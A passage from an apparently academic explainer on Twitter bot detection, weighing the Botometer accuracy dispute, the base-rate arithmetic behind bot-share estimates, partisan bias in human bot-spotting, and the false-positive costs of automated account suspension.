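Cresci and colleagues, who include several of Botometer's developers, replied to Hays and colleagues in a paper where they also criticize Gallwitz and Kreil's work. They make five main objections.

Critics say that Gallwitz and Kreil chose unrepresentative accounts. This is true of the part of the study that reports that Botometer flagged 47% of Congress members as bots in 2018 and 12% of Nobel laureates in 2019, but Gallwitz and Kreil say that such lists can't show how reliable the tool is in ordinary use. The objection doesn't apply to the study's two samples of flagged accounts.

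They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil tried to replicate an election study with a different version of Botometer from the one it had used. That study estimated that 9.9% of the parties' followers were bots, compared with 52% in the replication. The objection is reasonable, so the replication doesn't disprove the original estimate. But users should be wary too, because a cut-off of 0.76 evidently meant something quite different after an update.

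The objection that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the flagged followers is weaker, because an estimate's precision depends on the number of accounts inspected, not on the fraction. If the sample was representative and the labels were right, finding no bots among 109 accounts makes it unlikely that more than about 3% of the flagged followers were bots.

Cresci and colleagues also argue that Gallwitz and Kreil counted suspended accounts as human. But in the vaccine sample, the 11 missing accounts were left out. Even if all 11 had been bots, only 16 of the 132 flags would have been right.

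Cresci and colleagues' best objection to Gallwitz and Kreil concerns the definition of a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil published no labelling rules and treated people who cross-posted through apps as human. Cresci and colleagues would count some partly automated accounts as bots and prefer a scale to a yes/no label. But Gallwitz and Kreil's paper describes only eight of the 109 flagged party followers as having posted through other platforms or games, so relabelling all eight as bots would still leave 93% of the flags wrong. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser answered a similar objection by checking 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged. Only one, who had linked her Facebook page to Twitter, showed signs of automation.

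Gallwitz and Kreil cite two other teams that also found few bots. One inspected 500 accounts that had discussed masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. The other checked 68 flagged accounts and found that one was automated.

Gallwitz and Kreil go too far when they conclude that nobody has shown a credible example of a malicious social bot. The fox8 bots, found a year later, are clear examples. Botometer missed nearly all of them, so despite its false positives, it was not simply too quick to label accounts as bots.

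*Botometer 101* (2022), a guide by Botometer's developers, advises researchers to compare score distributions between groups instead of counting accounts above a cut-off, and to test any cut-off on accounts they have labelled themselves. It also warns that scores change and advises against using them to attack others. The developers' later guide, *Social Bots*, recommends labelling accounts from the setting under study as the best solution.

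Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree about labelling but disagree about comparing score distributions. In their data, the distributions differed in shape among all-human groups, and also among mixed groups with the same share of bots. A higher average score in one discussion might therefore mean only that its participants tweet in German or rarely tweet.

### Counting bots and filtering them out

Many studies estimate the share of bots by counting flags. The share of accounts that a detector flags is

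*q* = *r*π + *f*(1 − π)

With 5% bots, the detector from the start of this section flags 9.25% of accounts, nearly twice the true share. With 1% bots, it flags 5.85%, nearly six times the true share. It overestimates the share of bots whenever fewer than a third of the accounts are bots, and underestimates it when more are.

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that this method is circular, because choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming a base rate, which is the quantity the study is supposed to measure. They add that it could work only if the scores of bots and humans hardly overlapped. The criticism is right about raw counts, but overlap is not fatal if *r* and *f* are known, since rearranging the formula gives

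π = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For *q* = 0.0925, this returns the correct 5%. But the estimate is very sensitive to *f*. If a researcher believes the false positive rate is 7% when it is really 5%, the estimate falls to 2.7%. The researcher therefore needs to measure both rates on accounts from the population under study, instead of taking them from a benchmark.

Estimates can also differ because they count different things. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (Varol, 2022) compares two well-known figures. One is Twitter's estimate that about 5% of its "monetizable daily active" accounts, meaning those that logged in on a given day, were false or spam. The company warned investors that the real number could be higher. This estimate could include spam accounts run by people and might leave out harmless bots, such as one that posts the weather.

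The second is a 2017 estimate by Varol and other researchers that 9–15% of active accounts behaved like bots. They used Botometer to classify 14 million English-language accounts with more than 200 tweets in total and more than 90 in the previous three months. The two figures could both be right or both be wrong, so the gap between them was poor evidence in the 2022 dispute over whether Twitter had understated its bot problem.

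Other studies remove bots first and then analyse the remaining accounts. In the example with 5% bots, removing every flagged account lowers the share of bots to about 0.6%, but it also removes 4,750 people, who are unlikely to be typical. In the study of masks, many of the people Botometer had flagged were simply very active. Removing 5% of the people could therefore remove far more than 5% of what people wrote, and make a discussion look calmer or less partisan than it was.

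Studies of the flagged accounts have a worse problem, because 51% of those accounts in this example belong to people. Suppose 40% of bots' posts and 10% of humans' posts are about politics. If the flagged people post like other people, and all accounts post equally often, a study will report that about 25% of bots' posts are political.

### How well people spot bots

Checking flagged accounts by hand helps only if the checkers can recognise bots. The paid workers in Cresci and colleagues' 2017 experiment missed most of the newer bots. Experienced researchers may do better. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser believe they can still identify bots by combining classifiers with close inspection, but neither they nor Gallwitz and Kreil could confirm most of their verdicts with the accounts' owners.

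People's politics also affects their judgement of which accounts are bots. In *Disagree?* (2021), 151 participants judged whether each of 24 Twitter accounts was a human or a bot. For a subgroup of participants, the results supported the hypothesis that people suspect ambiguous accounts whose opinions they oppose. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), supporters of the Democratic president tended to suspect Republican content and vice versa, and participants mostly used detection software to confirm an opinion they already held. *Not our kind of crowd!*, a study of American voters, likewise found that partisanship distorts people's ability to identify bots.

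On Twitter, "bot" also became an insult. *You are a Bot!* (2023) analyses accusations going back to the platform's first years and warns against naively using them to train or test detectors. A detector trained on them could learn which opinions attract accusations.

*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026), the largest study of private suspicions, uses Botometer's logs from September 2020 to June 2023. Without bulk users, the logs contain about 1.2 million checks of 834,749 accounts. Only 16.5% of these accounts scored 0.8 or higher, and 31.5% scored 0.2 or lower. This suggests that a user's suspicion is fairly weak evidence that an account is a bot. But these figures don't show how often the suspicions were correct, because the scores are unreliable too and the logs don't record why someone looked up an account.

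The accounts that people checked with Botometer had four times as many followers as a typical Twitter account and were about twice as old. Political, promotional and cryptocurrency accounts were overrepresented, while fan accounts were underrepresented, even though many fan accounts post constantly and repetitively under pseudonyms, as bots are thought to. People may suspect accounts more for what they promote than for how automated they look. Elmas notes another possibility, that Botometer's mostly English-speaking users rarely came across fans of Korean pop groups.

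Suspicion was more informative when several people shared it. Elmas identified 801 accounts that at least five people had checked on the same day. Of these, 28.3% scored 0.8 or higher. X had suspended 22.3% of them by August 2026, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. Platforms suspend accounts for many reasons, so the higher suspension rate doesn't prove that the crowds had found bots. Scores tended to be lower when a crowd checked someone who was mostly replying to others, which may mean that these crowds were often checking argumentative people.

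Botometer let visitors comment on its verdicts, and some of the people affected did so. Of the 5,710 responses, 3,528 labelled the account human. In 35% of the explanations for that label, visitors asserted that the writer was human, and in 27% they cited a personal connection to the account's owner.

### Three uses of a score

A researcher can estimate how many bots a population contains even if the detector misclassifies many accounts, as long as they know how often it mistakes humans for bots and bots for humans. A detector with a false positive rate of 5% is good enough if someone has measured that rate on several hundred humans from the same population, although the estimate will still be rough when bots are rare.

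Ranking accounts for human review depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs neither calibration nor a correct base rate. The base rate still determines how much of the reviewers' time is wasted. At five minutes per account, reviewing the 9,250 flagged accounts would take about 770 hours, and just over half of that time would be spent on accounts run by people. Reviewers who see the score first may defer to it or look for reasons to agree with it, so hiding the score and mixing in some accounts that the detector cleared would be safer.

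Suspending accounts automatically requires a far lower false positive rate. Twitter reported 237.8 million monetizable daily users in mid-2022. If 5% were bots, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would suspend 11 million people. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, 98% of the suspensions would be correct, but 226,000 people would still lose their accounts.

The usual benchmarks are too small to show that a detector meets that standard. Even if the detector makes no errors, a test needs about 3,000 human accounts to establish with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%. The TwiBot-20 test set has roughly 540, so a perfect result would only show that the rate is probably below about 0.6%, and only for people like those in the dataset.

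Checking accounts repeatedly raises the risk of false accusations further. If a platform scored every account daily and suspended it the first time its score crossed the cut-off, it would suspend people whose scores were high for only one day. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data, 3.1% of the humans in the hand-labelled set crossed the 0.76 cut-off at least once in three months. Requiring a high score on several separate days would avoid some of these errors, but it would not protect people whose ordinary behaviour always looks automated.

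A platform can also reduce the harm its mistakes cause. A wrongly flagged person who is willing and able to complete an identity check, such as the one X introduced in October 2026, loses a few minutes, so a platform can justify a lower cut-off for these checks than for suspension.
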